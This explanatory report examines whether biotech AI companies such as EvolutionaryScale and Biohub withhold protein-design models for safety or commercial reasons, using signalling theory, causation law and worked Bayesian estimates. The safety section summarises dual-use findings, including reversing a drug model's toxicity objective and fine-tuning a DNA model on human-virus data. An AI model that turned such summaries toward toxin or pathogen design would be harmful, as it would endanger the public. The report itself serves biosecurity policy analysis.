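# Commercial and safety reasons for restricted release by biotech AI companies

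## What biotech AI companies release, what they withhold, and the two reasons given

Companies that build AI models for designing proteins and drugs rarely publish everything they make. In June 2024 EvolutionaryScale, a start-up in New York, announced ESM3, a family of models that generate new proteins. Anyone who filled in a form could download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The company offered the largest version, which has 98 billion, only through its own online service. Scientists had to request access, and in its launch announcement, *ESM3*, the company promised priority to work likely to advance scientific knowledge.

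A company might split its releases this way for safety or commercial reasons. A powerful protein model might help someone make a toxin or alter a virus, and the company can lower that risk by controlling who uses it. The company also hopes to earn money from the model. Outsiders mostly see the decision, which can look the same whatever the reason.

### Biological design tools and their weights

A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data that predicts or designs molecules such as proteins, DNA or drugs. One common type is the protein language model, such as ESM3. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. During training, engineers hide some of the letters in known proteins and the model learns to fill the gaps. ESM3's developers trained it on 2.78 billion natural proteins, hiding parts of the data on each protein's sequence,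 three-dimensional structure and function. To fill the gaps well, the model must learn something about which chains fold and work. To generate a new protein, a user starts with every position blank, or with a few fragments fixed, and the model fills in the rest step by step.

At launch, EvolutionaryScale demonstrated ESM3 by using it to design new versions of green fluorescent protein, which makes jellyfish glow and which biologists use to see inside cells. The team gave ESM3 the structure of a few amino acids at the protein's core and tested 96 of its designs in the laboratory. Several glowed, including one that was very different from any natural protein but fifty times dimmer than natural versions. The team started again from that dim protein, tested 96 more designs, and found one about as bright as natural versions. It differed from its nearest known relative at 96 of 229 amino acid positions.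 The designs still needed laboratory testing, as is usual with these tools.

Training produces a set of learned numbers, the weights. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers, alter it and share copies without involving the developer. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the release of weights irreversible. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can take a file down, which deters casual users, but copies remain on private machines and other sites. The developer can fix a hosted model for every user at once, but people who have downloaded a model may never install the fix. A company that withholds its weights can still publish them later.

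### Five developers

Alexander Rives and colleagues started EvolutionaryScale after leaving Meta, which disbanded their protein research team in 2023 (Goldman, *Meta axed his AI biology research team*, 2024). Biohub, a non-profit research organisation started by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, later recruited the EvolutionaryScale team (Rosetta Commons, *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution to design disease target*, 2026). In May 2026, Biohub released new ESM models openly.

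Isomorphic Labs, a London spin-off of Google DeepMind, designs drugs with a proprietary system called IsoDDE. Profluent uses language models to design proteins, including gene editors. Its founder, Ali Madani, previously led the work on ProGen, one of the first protein language models to produce working enzymes. The investment firm Flagship Pioneering founded Generate Biomedicines in 2018. The company uses its models to develop its own medicines and has an asthma antibody in late-stage clinical trials.

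### What a developer can release, and to whom

"Releasing a model" can mean several things, because a developer can publish or keep back each part separately:

- **The paper** describes the method or only the results. Isomorphic's 27-page report on IsoDDE falls at the sparse end. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, called the system a major advance in Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, and added that "we know nothing of the details".
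- **The code** comes in two parts, one for running a finished model and one for training it. Code for running a model is of little use without the weights, though training code lets a well-funded group attempt its own version.
- **The weights** give the holder the working model.
- **The training data** let others check what the model learned from, including whether its makers practised data exclusion, the removal of hazardous sequences such as those of certain viruses.
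- **Hosted access** lets people send queries to a model on the company's or a cloud partner's computers and receive the outputs. Programmers reach it through an API, a connection between one piece of software and another.
- **Designed molecules** are the model's products. A published sequence lets another laboratory make and test that one protein, but gives it no means of designing the next.

Developers often release some parts of a model without the others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that catalogues AI models, found that about 58% of the biology models in its database had code available for running them, but only about 23% had open weights.

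Different combinations give different degrees of access, which the table lists from most open to most closed. Two examples come from outside the five developers: Evo 2, a DNA model from the non-profit Arc Institute, and AlphaProteo, Google DeepMind's protein-design system.

| Degree of access | What an outsider gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully open | Weights, code and training data, with few or no limits on use | Evo 2 |
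| Open weights | Weights and code, with or without the training data | Biohub's ESMFold2 |
| Click-through download | Weights, after registering and accepting terms | The smallest ESM3 in 2024 |
| Hosted access | Answers to queries | The 98-billion-parameter ESM3 |
| Selected users | Use by invitation or contract | AlphaProteo |
| Results only | A report of what the model can do | The version of IsoDDE in Isomorphic's report |
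| Total secrecy | Nothing, perhaps not even news that the model exists | Unannounced in-house models |

No one knows how many models belong in the last row. Epoch AI acknowledges that it knows little about the models that biotech and pharmaceutical companies build for their own use.

The largest practical difference is between a click-through download and hosted access. To download the small ESM3, users filled in a form on EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* with their name, country, role, affiliation and intended use, and ticked boxes accepting the licence and promising non-commercial use. They gave no proof of any of this. The terms were legally binding, but someone willing to lie or break them could get the same file as everyone else, and the company could not see how they used it. Hugging Face calls downloads behind this kind of form "gated". In the stricter sense, a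 gated model is one that outsiders can use only through a hosted service or a contract, without being able to download its weights. Its owner can see the queries, refuse some of them, charge for them and close accounts.

### The safety rationale

The safety reason for restricting release is to reduce deliberate or accidental biological harm, and some laboratory and computational results support it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes how researchers took a drug-discovery model that steered away from toxicity, reversed that goal, and within hours had tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules. Bengio and colleagues note that some tools can produce modified designs of known toxins such as ricin. Other scientists used Evo and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, and 16 of the genomes worked in the laboratory.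 Bacteriophages are viruses that infect bacteria, not people, but the experiment extended AI design from single proteins to whole working viruses.

Access matters so much, on this view, because developers have little control over a model after releasing it. A chatbot can be trained to refuse a request for a weapon, but a protein model receives sequences and structures, which don't show what the user intends, so it has no basis for refusing. Excluding dangerous data from training also gives limited protection once the weights are public. Evo 2's developers left out viruses known to infect humans, but other researchers then fine-tuned the model (continued its training) on data from 110 such viruses, and it gained a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that escape immunity.

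Many companies that manufacture DNA to order provide a later safeguard by comparing each order with lists of known hazards. Chan and colleagues describe a study in which existing checks did not reliably catch dangerous proteins redesigned with AI tools, although revised checks did much better. They conclude that access control is the most important safeguard, because a developer can monitor use, screen outputs and cut off users only while it still runs the model.

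Because a model's release cannot be undone, the argument for restriction also depends on which mistake would be worse. A company that restricts a harmless model delays useful research, but it can correct the mistake by releasing the model later. It cannot take back a dangerous model once released, and the people harmed might have had no dealings with the company. Someone who accepts this argument can favour restriction even if they think the danger is unlikely.

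There are serious objections to withholding models for safety. According to Chan and colleagues, no published study reports a successful laboratory test of a novel human pathogen designed by AI. A dangerous pathogen must combine several traits, such as efficient replication and the ability to spread, and the laboratory skill needed to make one remains a substantial barrier. Withholding a model also achieves less when similar ones are already available. Bengio and colleagues therefore discuss "marginal risk", the danger a release adds to that of existing tools, but they warn that a series of small increases can add up to a large one.

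Open models have protective uses too. In its launch announcement, EvolutionaryScale cited work in which BioNTech and InstaDeep adapted an earlier ESM model to coronavirus data and flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization named them. The company also argued that sharing research and code helps reduce risk. So a developer that cares only about safety could still decide to publish.

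### The commercial rationale

The commercial reason for restricting release is to protect revenue, intellectual property or a lead over competitors. Companies spend heavily on training before they earn any income. Epoch AI estimates that a training run about the size of ESM3's costs in the high millions of dollars, not counting salaries, laboratory tests and earlier attempts. Investors covered these costs expecting a return. EvolutionaryScale raised more than $142 million in its first round, according to *EvolutionaryScale launches with ESM3* (2024), a press release from Amazon, one of the investors. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that the company planned to earn money from licence fees, partnerships and shares of revenue.

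Free weights would have undercut much of that plan. A pharmaceutical company with its own computers has little reason to pay for a service if it can legally download and use the same model. A competitor could also build on the model. Under EvolutionaryScale's terms for its hosted service, by contrast, a company trying the models in a research preview had to stop when the preview ended or ask about a paid licence.

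A drug developer may never offer its model as a product, and may instead use it to find good molecules before competitors do. In its share prospectus, Generate Biomedicines (2026) describes a cycle in which models propose proteins, the company's laboratories make and measure them, and the results improve the models. The company expects this cycle to give it a "compounding data advantage". Publishing the weights would give competitors some of the benefit of experiments they had not paid for. The prospectus offered $400 million of shares, and pharmaphorum's *Flagship's AI-focused Generate Biomedicines files IPO* (2026) described the company's alliances as potentially worth more than $1 billion with Novartis and up to $1.9 billion with Amgen.

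Isomorphic's position is similar. Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $2.1 billion of new funding in May 2026. The company has agreements with Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly and Novartis, and its own drug programmes. Its president, Max Jaderberg, told Scientific American that versions of IsoDDE made for partnerships draw on different data sources. Contracts covering such data might prevent a company from releasing a model even if it wanted to.

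A company gains more from secrecy the longer its lead lasts. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed the open-source drug-discovery model Boltz-2, doubted that proprietary data had been essential to IsoDDE's reported results and expected others to match and surpass them. Releasing a free model can also bring in revenue, since people who build on it may later want the company's stronger one. Even so, a company with investors and no large income from other sources has a business reason to keep its best model private, regardless of concerns about biological weapons.

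### Why both reasons can produce the same decision

The two reasons overlap because commercial value and potential for harm tend to grow with the same abilities. Larger versions of ESM3 solved harder design problems. A model that is better at designing a protein to bind a chosen human target is more useful to a drug company, and may also be more useful to someone designing a toxin, since many toxins work by binding to human proteins. A company worried about either misuse or revenue would therefore hold back its strongest model first.

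The same practical arrangements can also serve both commercial and safety purposes. Accounts on a hosted service let a company identify users for billing or investigation. Query records can show how much someone owes or whether they have been asking about dangerous proteins. On the page for the small ESM3 model, the developer announced the removal of virus data and, in the licence summary, forbade drug development.

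A company can restrict a release for both reasons. Its safety staff and its investors can support the same restriction on different grounds, so a public statement that mentions only safety may be sincere but incomplete. A company that cites only its competitive position may also have carefully assessed the biological risks and kept the assessment private.

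## How a motive can be inferred from a release decision

If two motives would lead a company to the same decision, the decision alone can't show which one was at work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does not publish its weights. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has for years given the safety reason that a developer can't control published weights. After Anthropic did not sign an open letter about open weights in 2026, The Next Web quoted a critic who said that open weights compete with the company's "corporate economic strategy". Either motive would lead Anthropic to keep its weights private, so its decision to do so is not evidence for one over the other.

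Economists have a formal version of this problem. Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), model a person deciding how much to contribute to a good cause. Leaving reputation aside, the person's gain from contributing an amount *a* is

(*v*ₐ + *v*ᵧ × *y*) × *a* − *C*(*a*)

Here *v*ₐ is how much the person cares about the cause, *v*ᵧ is how much they care about money, *y* is the payment for each unit contributed, and *C*(*a*) is the cost of contributing. The person responds only to the sum in the first bracket. A large contribution could come from someone generous or from someone greedy and well paid, and observers can't tell which. The larger the payment, the less observers can infer about generosity from the contribution.

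A company may restrict a model because it is concerned about misuse, because the restriction protects revenue, or both. If no revenue were at stake, the restriction would reflect concern about misuse alone. Most biotech companies have substantial revenue at stake, so an outsider has to look for details of the restriction that would differ depending on the motive.

### The question and four possible cases

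One way to infer the motive for a restriction is to ask whether the company would have imposed it without a commercial interest in doing so. Nobody can observe the answer directly, because that situation did not arise. This question is narrower than whether the company cares about safety, since its staff may sincerely worry about misuse but not enough to have withheld a model at their own expense.

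Lawyers face the same difficulty when an employer fires someone for several reasons. In *A Rosetta Stone for Causation*, Katz (2018) distinguishes two ideas that people often confuse. A reason is *necessary* if the decision would not have happened without it, and *independently sufficient* if it would have produced the decision on its own. Katz builds on a graph by the legal scholar Andrew Verstein, which gives each motive a strength and sets the threshold for action at 1. The table applies this scheme to a restricted model. Its numbers are invented and show only relative strength, since motives have no unit of measurement.

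| Case | Strength of safety and commercial reasons | With no commercial interest, the company would | With no safety concern, the company would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the safety reason is sufficient | 1.2 and 0.5 | Restrict | Release |
| Only the commercial reason is sufficient | 0.5 and 1.2 | Release | Restrict |
| Each reason is sufficient | 1.2 and 1.2 | Restrict | Restrict |
| The company needs both reasons | 0.6 and 0.6 | Release | Release |

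Showing that a company had ample commercial reason to restrict a model does not show that its safety reason was false, since each reason may have been sufficient on its own. US employment lawyers make a similar distinction. Belton's *Mixed-motive Cases in Employment Discrimination Law Revisited* explains that in a pretext case the dispute is over which of two reasons motivated the decision, while in a mixed-motive case both did. Much public argument about AI companies treats every case as a pretext case by assuming that only one reason was real.

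A commercial motive weakens the evidence for a safety motive, up to a point. *The Cognitive Processing of Causal Knowledge* (2013) uses the example of a man named Holmes, who learns that his burglar alarm is ringing and then that there has been an earthquake. Earthquakes have set off the alarm before, so he concludes that he probably has not had a burglar. The earthquake "explains away" the alarm, but it does not make a burglary less likely than it was before the alarm rang. Similarly, someone who took a restriction as a sign of concern about misuse should give up most of that inference on learning that the company had money at stake, but shouldn't conclude that the concern was absent.

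This reasoning fails if the company needed both reasons to restrict its model. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), citing the psychologist Denis Hilton, limits discounting, or doubting one cause because another has been found, to cases where any of several possible causes could have produced the event. When several causes were all necessary, finding one is no reason to doubt the others. If a company would have restricted its model only for both reasons together, the restriction is evidence of both.

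It is easier to show that safety played some part in a release decision than that it was necessary to the decision. US employment law uses both tests in some contexts. An employer is liable if race played some role in a firing, but the worker gets full damages only if race was necessary to the decision. For AI companies, the weaker test is too easily met to be of much use, because almost any developer of powerful biological models has somebody on staff who worries about misuse.

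### Why a statement of concern carries little information

A company can say that it restricts a model for safety whether or not this is true, and saying so takes almost no money or effort. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows when an action can carry more information than such a message. In its example, an employer can't tell good workers from weaker ones before hiring. Good workers are worth 2 to the employer and weaker ones 1. All of them can buy education, which in this example doesn't affect their productivity. An amount *y* of education costs a weaker worker *y*, in money and effort, but a good worker only *y*/2.

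Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain level of education, *y\**, and 1 to everyone else. A weaker worker who reaches that level ends up with 2 − *y\**, and a good worker ends up with 2 − *y\**/2. The weaker worker won't bother if *y\** is above 1, and the good worker will if *y\** is below 2. At any level between 1 and 2, only the good workers get the education, so the employer can identify them by it. If education cost both groups the same, they would all make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing, so a signal has to cost less for those who have the hidden quality.

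A published statement of concern does not meet this condition, because publishing one is about as easy for a company that is indifferent to misuse as for one that is worried about it. Removing data on dangerous viruses from a model's training set does meet it. Both companies might lose the same sales to vaccine developers, but the worried company values the lower risk of misuse, which partly offsets the loss, so it is more likely to remove the data.

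However, breaking a public promise can harm an AI developer, which may lose the trust of customers and regulators. Spence limits his model to people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation, whereas AI developers release models year after year. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this kind of promise "tying hands" and lists three other kinds of signal. Sunk costs, such as the expense of a testing facility, are incurred from the start. Instalment costs, such as those of continuing verification, fall due later. Reducible costs are paid up front, but the company can recover them over time. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) points out that everyone would like the benefits of making a commitment without the burden of keeping it. All four kinds of signal therefore depend on someone noticing if the company backs out.

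### Five tests

Five features of a restriction can help to separate the motives. The names of the tests are this report's own.

The **payment test** is whether paying lifts the restriction. If the motive is commercial, it should, because the company no longer has a reason to keep the customer out. Under a safety motive, paying customers should face the same checks as anyone else, since someone who can pay may still plan to make a toxin. The test can mislead because a sales process may include checks that outsiders don't see. A contract with a large pharmaceutical company, for example, establishes who the customer is far better than a web form does. Identity checks can also serve commercial ends, such as keeping out competitors.

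The **coverage test** compares what the company restricts with what is dangerous. If the motive is safety, the company should restrict hazardous abilities, such as designing toxins or altering viruses that infect people, for every user. If the motive is commercial, it should restrict whatever customers would pay for. A licence that forbids drug development but does not mention toxins would fit the commercial pattern. The U.S. Supreme Court (2011) applied similar reasoning to a California law on violent video games. The state had not restricted other media, including Saturday morning cartoons, whose effects on children were indistinguishable from those of the games. The Court said that this raised serious doubts about whether the state was pursuing the interest it claimed.

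It is hard to infer a motive from what a restriction covers when the model is biological, because its valuable and dangerous abilities overlap. A company that can't separate a model's safe uses from its harmful ones may withhold the whole model for safety, which looks the same as protecting a product. A narrow restriction can also mislead, as when a company blocks only virus design because none of its customers wants it.

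The **cost test** asks whether the company gave up revenue or performance. A commercial motive predicts restrictions that pay for themselves, while a safety motive predicts at least some that don't, such as turning away a profitable customer or accepting a weaker model. In Bénabou and Tirole's terms, the company is then contributing even though *y* is zero or negative. Such a sacrifice is good evidence of concern for safety, but its absence is only weak evidence against that concern, since a sensible company will first take precautions that sacrifice little. Outsiders also have trouble seeing the costs. CSET warns that commercial actors may think about costs differently from governments. A company might also accept a loss now to win favour with regulators later.

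Motives are easier to tell apart when the same person chooses repeatedly in different circumstances. *The motive cocktail in altruistic behaviors* describes experiments in which 157 people in a laboratory and 1,258 online made choices about helping victims or punishing wrongdoers across 100 situations. A model with seven motives fitted the choices best. No biotech company makes 100 comparable release decisions, but companies' circumstances do change. The **change test** is to check what happened to the restriction when the owner, the competition or the assessed risk changed. A commercially motivated restriction should loosen when the company no longer needs the revenue, while one motivated by safety should stay in place until the assessed risk falls or a better safeguard is available.

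A company's motive is hard to infer when one event changes both its commercial and its safety reasons for restricting release, as can happen. When a competitor publishes an equally good model, the company's own model loses some of its market value, and withholding it prevents less misuse. The company then has less reason to withhold the model, whichever motive it had. Similarly, a new owner may bring both a new source of income and new staff who judge the danger differently.

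The **record test** is whether a dated risk assessment exists from before the decision, specific enough for others to check. Someone probably looked into the danger first if safety drove the decision, but the safety reason may appear only afterwards if something else did. A well-known legal example is the dispute over the 2020 US census. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross wanted to add a citizenship question and said that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. According to Justia's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), a summary of the ruling, Ross had begun work on the question a week after taking office, with no sign of concern for that law. His staff had tried to get other agencies to request the question before settling on the voting-rights reason. The Supreme Court concluded that the stated reason did not adequately explain the decision. It did not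 object to mixed motives as such. In a passage that appears in LexisNexis' *Ross' Rationale for Census Citizenship Question 'Contrived'* (2019), the Court said that an agency may typically have both stated and unstated reasons, but that the only stated reason here seemed contrived.

The Court could examine internal government documents, but people outside a private company usually see only what it publishes. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) defines a verifiable claim as one for which people can use evidence and arguments to assess how likely it is to be true. "Experts tested this model on these tasks in March, with these results" meets that definition, but "we take biosecurity seriously" does not. A company can publish a detailed record of this kind. In April 2026, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic published a 244-page account of Claude Mythos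 Preview, a model it was withholding from the public because of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic gave selected technology partners access so that they could strengthen their defences.

A good record can show that the company found a danger, but not that it would have acted on the danger if doing so lost money. A missing record is also ambiguous. A small company may never have written one, or a company may have withheld it because a detailed account of how to misuse a biological model could help someone do so.

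Companies can also learn to pass tests like these. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* lists "fakeability" among the problems of any signal and notes that a signal's meaning can shift as people respond to the incentives around it. If journalists start looking for risk assessments, companies will produce more of them, including some that had no influence on any decision. Critics can misuse the tests too, since an opponent determined to find bad faith can find some commercial benefit in nearly every restriction. In the census case, Justice Clarence Thomas warned that the Court had opened "a Pandora's box" of challenges based on pretext, as Mondaq's *Supreme Court Sends 2020 Census Citizenship Question Back* reports.

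### Explanations other than safety and commerce

Sometimes a company restricts access because of a government order, not for commercial or safety reasons of its own. On 12 June 2026 the US government banned foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A day later Anthropic suspended access for everyone, and the government lifted its directive less than three weeks after issuing it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Someone who applied the change test knowing only the dates on which access stopped and resumed might have wrongly concluded that Anthropic had suddenly become worried and then quickly reassessed.

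Fear of liability is harder to classify as commercial or safety-driven. Bengio and colleagues say that reputational, legal and commercial constraints all give leading developers an incentive to deploy models safely. A company that restricts a model to avoid lawsuits is protecting its money, but it is doing so because the model might hurt someone. Its restrictions will tend to fall on the dangerous uses, so it could pass the coverage test without any concern for the victims. Concern for reputation is hard to classify for much the same reason, and people judging others' good deeds don't treat it as the simple opposite of principle. *Virtue Discounting* reports only a moderate negative correlation (−0.46) between observers' perceptions of the two motives.

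Computing costs can also explain some limits on access. A company that runs a large model for outside users pays for the hardware, and may ration access or charge for it because it has too few machines. In that case, a fee would not be evidence of a wish to profit. Computing costs would not explain a decision to withhold the weights.

### A worked example

Evidence of this kind makes an explanation more or less likely, but seldom proves it or rules it out. Bayes' rule can be used to calculate the change. The numbers here are illustrative; nobody has measured them.

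Take a company that restricts a protein model, and an observer who gives a 50% chance that the safety reason alone would have been enough. This covers two of the four cases, the one where only the safety reason is sufficient and the one where each reason is. The observer then learns that the company admits paying customers without checking who they are. They estimate that 30% of companies with a sufficient safety reason would do this, compared with 90% of the rest. The new probability is

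(0.5 × 0.3) ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.15 ÷ 0.60 = 25%

Next, the observer discovers that the company removed hazardous virus data from the training set and accepted a noticeably weaker model as a result. They estimate that 60% of companies with a sufficient safety reason would do so, and 20% of the rest:

(0.25 × 0.6) ÷ (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2) = 0.15 ÷ 0.30 = 50%

The unchecked sales were three times as likely if the safety reason was insufficient, and the data exclusion was three times as likely if it was sufficient, so the two cancel and the observer's estimate returns to its starting point. An observer who began at 80% would also have ended at 80%. The result depends heavily on the estimates used. If half of the companies with a sufficient safety reason would skip the checks, rather than 30%, the first observer's final estimate rises to about 63%.

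The calculation assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent within each group of companies, which may well be wrong. A company that has removed the dangerous data might reasonably decide that it no longer needs to check its customers, so its unchecked sales are less suspicious. Suppose that, among companies with a sufficient safety reason that also exclude data, 45% skip the checks. The combined evidence then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27 for companies with a sufficient safety reason and, as before, 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for the others. This makes the final probability that the company has a sufficient safety reason 60%.

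### Two objections

Inferring a company's motive means working out what the company would have done in other circumstances, which doesn't require the company to have a mind. Courts ask the same question about employers and government departments, and Katz makes no claim about the psychology involved. This answers the objection that only people have motives, and that a company has no single reason for a restriction if its safety staff and investors support it on different grounds.

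What a restricted release shows about a company's motives depends partly on how the company makes decisions. If a release needs approval from both the safety staff and the commercial managers, either group can block it, so a safety or a commercial reason is enough for a restriction. If the company publishes by default and holds a model back only when both groups agree, it needs both reasons. Even with the same people holding the same opinions, whether one reason was enough would depend on the procedure, and outsiders rarely know which procedure a company follows.

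The other objection is that motives don't matter, because a restriction may reduce risk whatever the reason for it. A company that keeps its weights private only to collect fees still keeps them from a would-be poisoner. Good motives also don't guarantee good results. *The Open-Weight Paradox (2026)* argues that restricting access can leave users dependent on a few cloud providers without in itself making anyone safer. Someone who only wants to know how much protection a restriction gives today can reasonably ignore why the company imposed it.

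Motive matters more for predicting what the company will do next. If the commercial reason was enough by itself to cause the restriction and the safety reason was not, the company is likely to relax the restriction once it can earn more by doing so, even if the danger is unchanged. Motive also affects what other developers can learn from the decision. A developer that withholds a model at its own expense has probably seen something in it that worried its staff, and others with similar models should take note. If it would have withheld the model anyway to protect its revenue, the decision is much weaker evidence of danger.

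## What the companies say: safety frameworks and risk assessments

Other developers can learn from a decision to withhold a model only if they can find out what its developer knew about the danger. What companies publish about their own risk assessments is therefore the first evidence to examine. EvolutionaryScale and Biohub have both published such material, mainly to explain why they considered a release safe.

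### EvolutionaryScale's Responsible Development Framework

EvolutionaryScale announced a Responsible Development Framework when it launched ESM3 in June 2024. The company said that it drew inspiration from the Asilomar Conference of 1975, where scientists agreed on principles for the new techniques of genetic engineering. In its launch announcement, EvolutionaryScale listed four core tenets. It promised to:

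1. communicate the benefits and risks of its research;
2. evaluate the risk of its models "proactively and rigorously" before public deployment;
3. adopt strategies to reduce risk, including precautionary guardrails;
4. work with people in government, policy and civil society to keep them informed.

EvolutionaryScale's tenets are promises about future conduct. They don't specify any ability that would lead the company to withhold a model, or a test for finding it. An outsider can check whether the company published an evaluation, but can't tell from the tenets how it should have acted on the result.

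The second tenet, read naturally, applies to the largest ESM3 model as well as the small one. Outside scientists could use the 98-billion-parameter version through EvolutionaryScale's hosted service, which is a form of public deployment, and the company said on its website that it built and deployed all its models under the framework. It had therefore committed to assessing the large model before opening the service. It had not clearly committed to publishing the assessment, because its promise to communicate risks did not specify how much detail it would give.

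### The tests of ESM3

Most of what EvolutionaryScale made public about safety testing concerns its small, 1.4-billion-parameter model. In the README for its code, the company repeated the four tenets, said it had carried out "a variety of mitigations" for this model, and referred readers to its research paper for details. Science published the paper in January 2025.

As one mitigation, the developers removed viral sequences from the small model's training data, along with sequences from a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. This made the model noticeably worse on benchmarks involving viruses.

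Developers normally use a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with known answers, to show how good their model is. ESM3's developers turned an existing benchmark into a safety test, in which they want the model to score low on viral proteins. The Center for Health Security (2024) at Johns Hopkins University told NIST, the US standards agency, that this is a promising way to evaluate risk. Such a test is cheap to run, anyone with the model's weights can repeat it, and publishing the score reveals very little to a would-be attacker.

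A low benchmark score shows that the model learned less about viruses, but someone with the weights could continue its training on viral data, as other researchers did with Evo 2. A model that knows little about viruses could also still help someone design a toxin, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

EvolutionaryScale also relied on expert judgement. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the team said experts had tested the open model for safety and concluded that the benefits of releasing it outweighed the risks. To check this claim, a reader would need to know who the experts were, what they examined and whether the company paid them. It would also help to know whether any of them disagreed.

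The benchmark and the expert review support releasing the small model, but they don't explain why EvolutionaryScale withheld the weights of the large one. To explain that, the company would have needed to compare the two on a hazardous task and show that the larger model's extra ability was dangerous. In its launch announcement, the company compared model sizes on a useful task, designing proteins around a few amino acids in fixed positions, and gave no reason for withholding the larger models.

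Published risk assessments will tend to concern open models, whatever a company's motive for keeping others closed. Publishing weights is irreversible and invites criticism, so a developer has good reason to justify it in public, while few people demand a justification for a model that stays on the company's computers. A company that assessed only the model it was about to publish might therefore have withheld its large model purely for business reasons or out of sincere concern for safety.

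### Biohub's assessments in 2026

Biohub gave a fuller account of its procedure when it released ESMC, a protein language model, and ESMFold2, which predicts protein structures and can be used to design new proteins. According to *A world model of protein biology*, the page that accompanies the code, Biohub has set up a safety team to assess models before release and develop mitigations where necessary. The team considers biosafety (accidents), biosecurity (deliberate misuse) and comparable open models that already exist.

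The team assessed each part of the release:

- the ESMC models;
- ESMFold2;
- the sparse autoencoders, which translate ESMC's internal calculations into features that people can interpret;
- the ESM Atlas, a map of 6.8 billion proteins;
- the system for designing binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target.

In its press release, Biohub (2026) reported laboratory tests of its binder design system against five human proteins involved in cancer and immunity. Between 36% and 88% of the small designed proteins bound to their targets, as did 15% to 29% of the designs based on antibodies. Biohub released the design system openly, along with the weights of ESMC and ESMFold2, and described these decisions as "informed by" its risk assessments.

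In the model card for its language model, *ESMC*, Biohub describes tests of "capability uplift for specific misuse-relevant functional tasks", meaning how much the model adds to what someone could already do. Biohub reports the tasks and results in an appendix to its 2026 preprint, *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*. The model card itself doesn't show whether the tests found no uplift or some that the team considered acceptable, either of which could have informed a decision to release.

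Comparing a new model with existing open ones is a sensible way to estimate marginal risk, but the result depends on which models are already open, so each open release makes the next one look less risky. Biohub's scientists helped set this baseline with their earlier work on the ESM-2 family of models. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* reports that about one in five of the 1,196 models in its database are adaptations of an existing model, and that ESM-2 is by far the most common starting point.

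Biohub's account does better on the record test than EvolutionaryScale's launch announcement. Biohub names the team responsible, lists what it assessed, describes the basis for comparison and points to a detailed source. However, the same organisation made the models, tested them and decided to release them. Biohub says the tests came before the release, but its code page and model card don't give the test dates.

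Dates matter because companies can change web pages after a decision. EvolutionaryScale introduced ESMC in December 2024, before its team joined Biohub. The announcement, titled *ESM Cambrian*, is still on the old company website and still introduces the model "today", but its safety section now describes the work of Biohub's safety team. A reader could easily conclude that this team had assessed the model at its launch. On its own copy of the page, Biohub added a note that it had revised the post on 2 September 2026 to update the licensing information and preprint links, but did not mention the safety section. A page edited in 2026 can't show what anyone had assessed in 2024, though updating old pages after a change of owner is ordinary and no sign of deceit.

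### The responsible biodesign commitments

When ESM3 launched, Amazon said the scientific team behind the ESM models was also among more than 160 signatories of the responsible biodesign commitments, a voluntary framework for developing the technology responsibly.

The signatures are some evidence of the scientists' professional values, and a scientist who changes employer can keep honouring the promise. But investors and commercial managers who haven't signed have made no such promise, and they may influence what the company releases. The commitments also can't explain why EvolutionaryScale published the weights of one ESM3 model and withheld those of another. The same signatories did both, so they presumably considered both decisions compatible with their promise.

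### What silence shows

A company may have assessed the risks of its models even if the press release announcing them doesn't mention safety. Biohub's press release of 27 May 2026 doesn't mention its safety team or risk assessments, and quotes its co-founder, Priscilla Chan, on how open science speeds up discovery. However, Biohub's code page describes an assessment of every component.

The same caution applies to companies that release much less, such as Isomorphic Labs, Profluent and Generate Biomedicines. A drug developer that has never offered its model to the public has little reason to explain why outsiders can't download it, and its public documents usually have other purposes. Generate's prospectus, for example, was written for people deciding whether to buy shares. US companies must describe the main risks of an investment in a prospectus, so a company should include misuse of its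 model if it thinks that could seriously damage the business. Leaving misuse out would show only that the company did not see it as a major financial risk. Its scientists might still have considered misuse, and the company might have had more than commercial reasons for keeping the model private.

How much silence reveals depends on how likely the company was to speak. Suppose an observer gives a 50% chance that a company had a sufficient safety reason for withholding its model. The company often publishes material about safety, and the observer estimates that it would have stated such a reason 70% of the time if it had one. Without a sufficient safety reason, it would still have claimed one 40% of the time. The company says nothing, so the new probability is

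(0.5 × 0.3) ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.15 ÷ 0.45 = 33%

Now take a company that hardly ever discusses its models. It would have stated a safety reason 10% of the time if it had a sufficient one, and 5% of the time otherwise. Its silence gives

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.45 ÷ 0.925 = 49%

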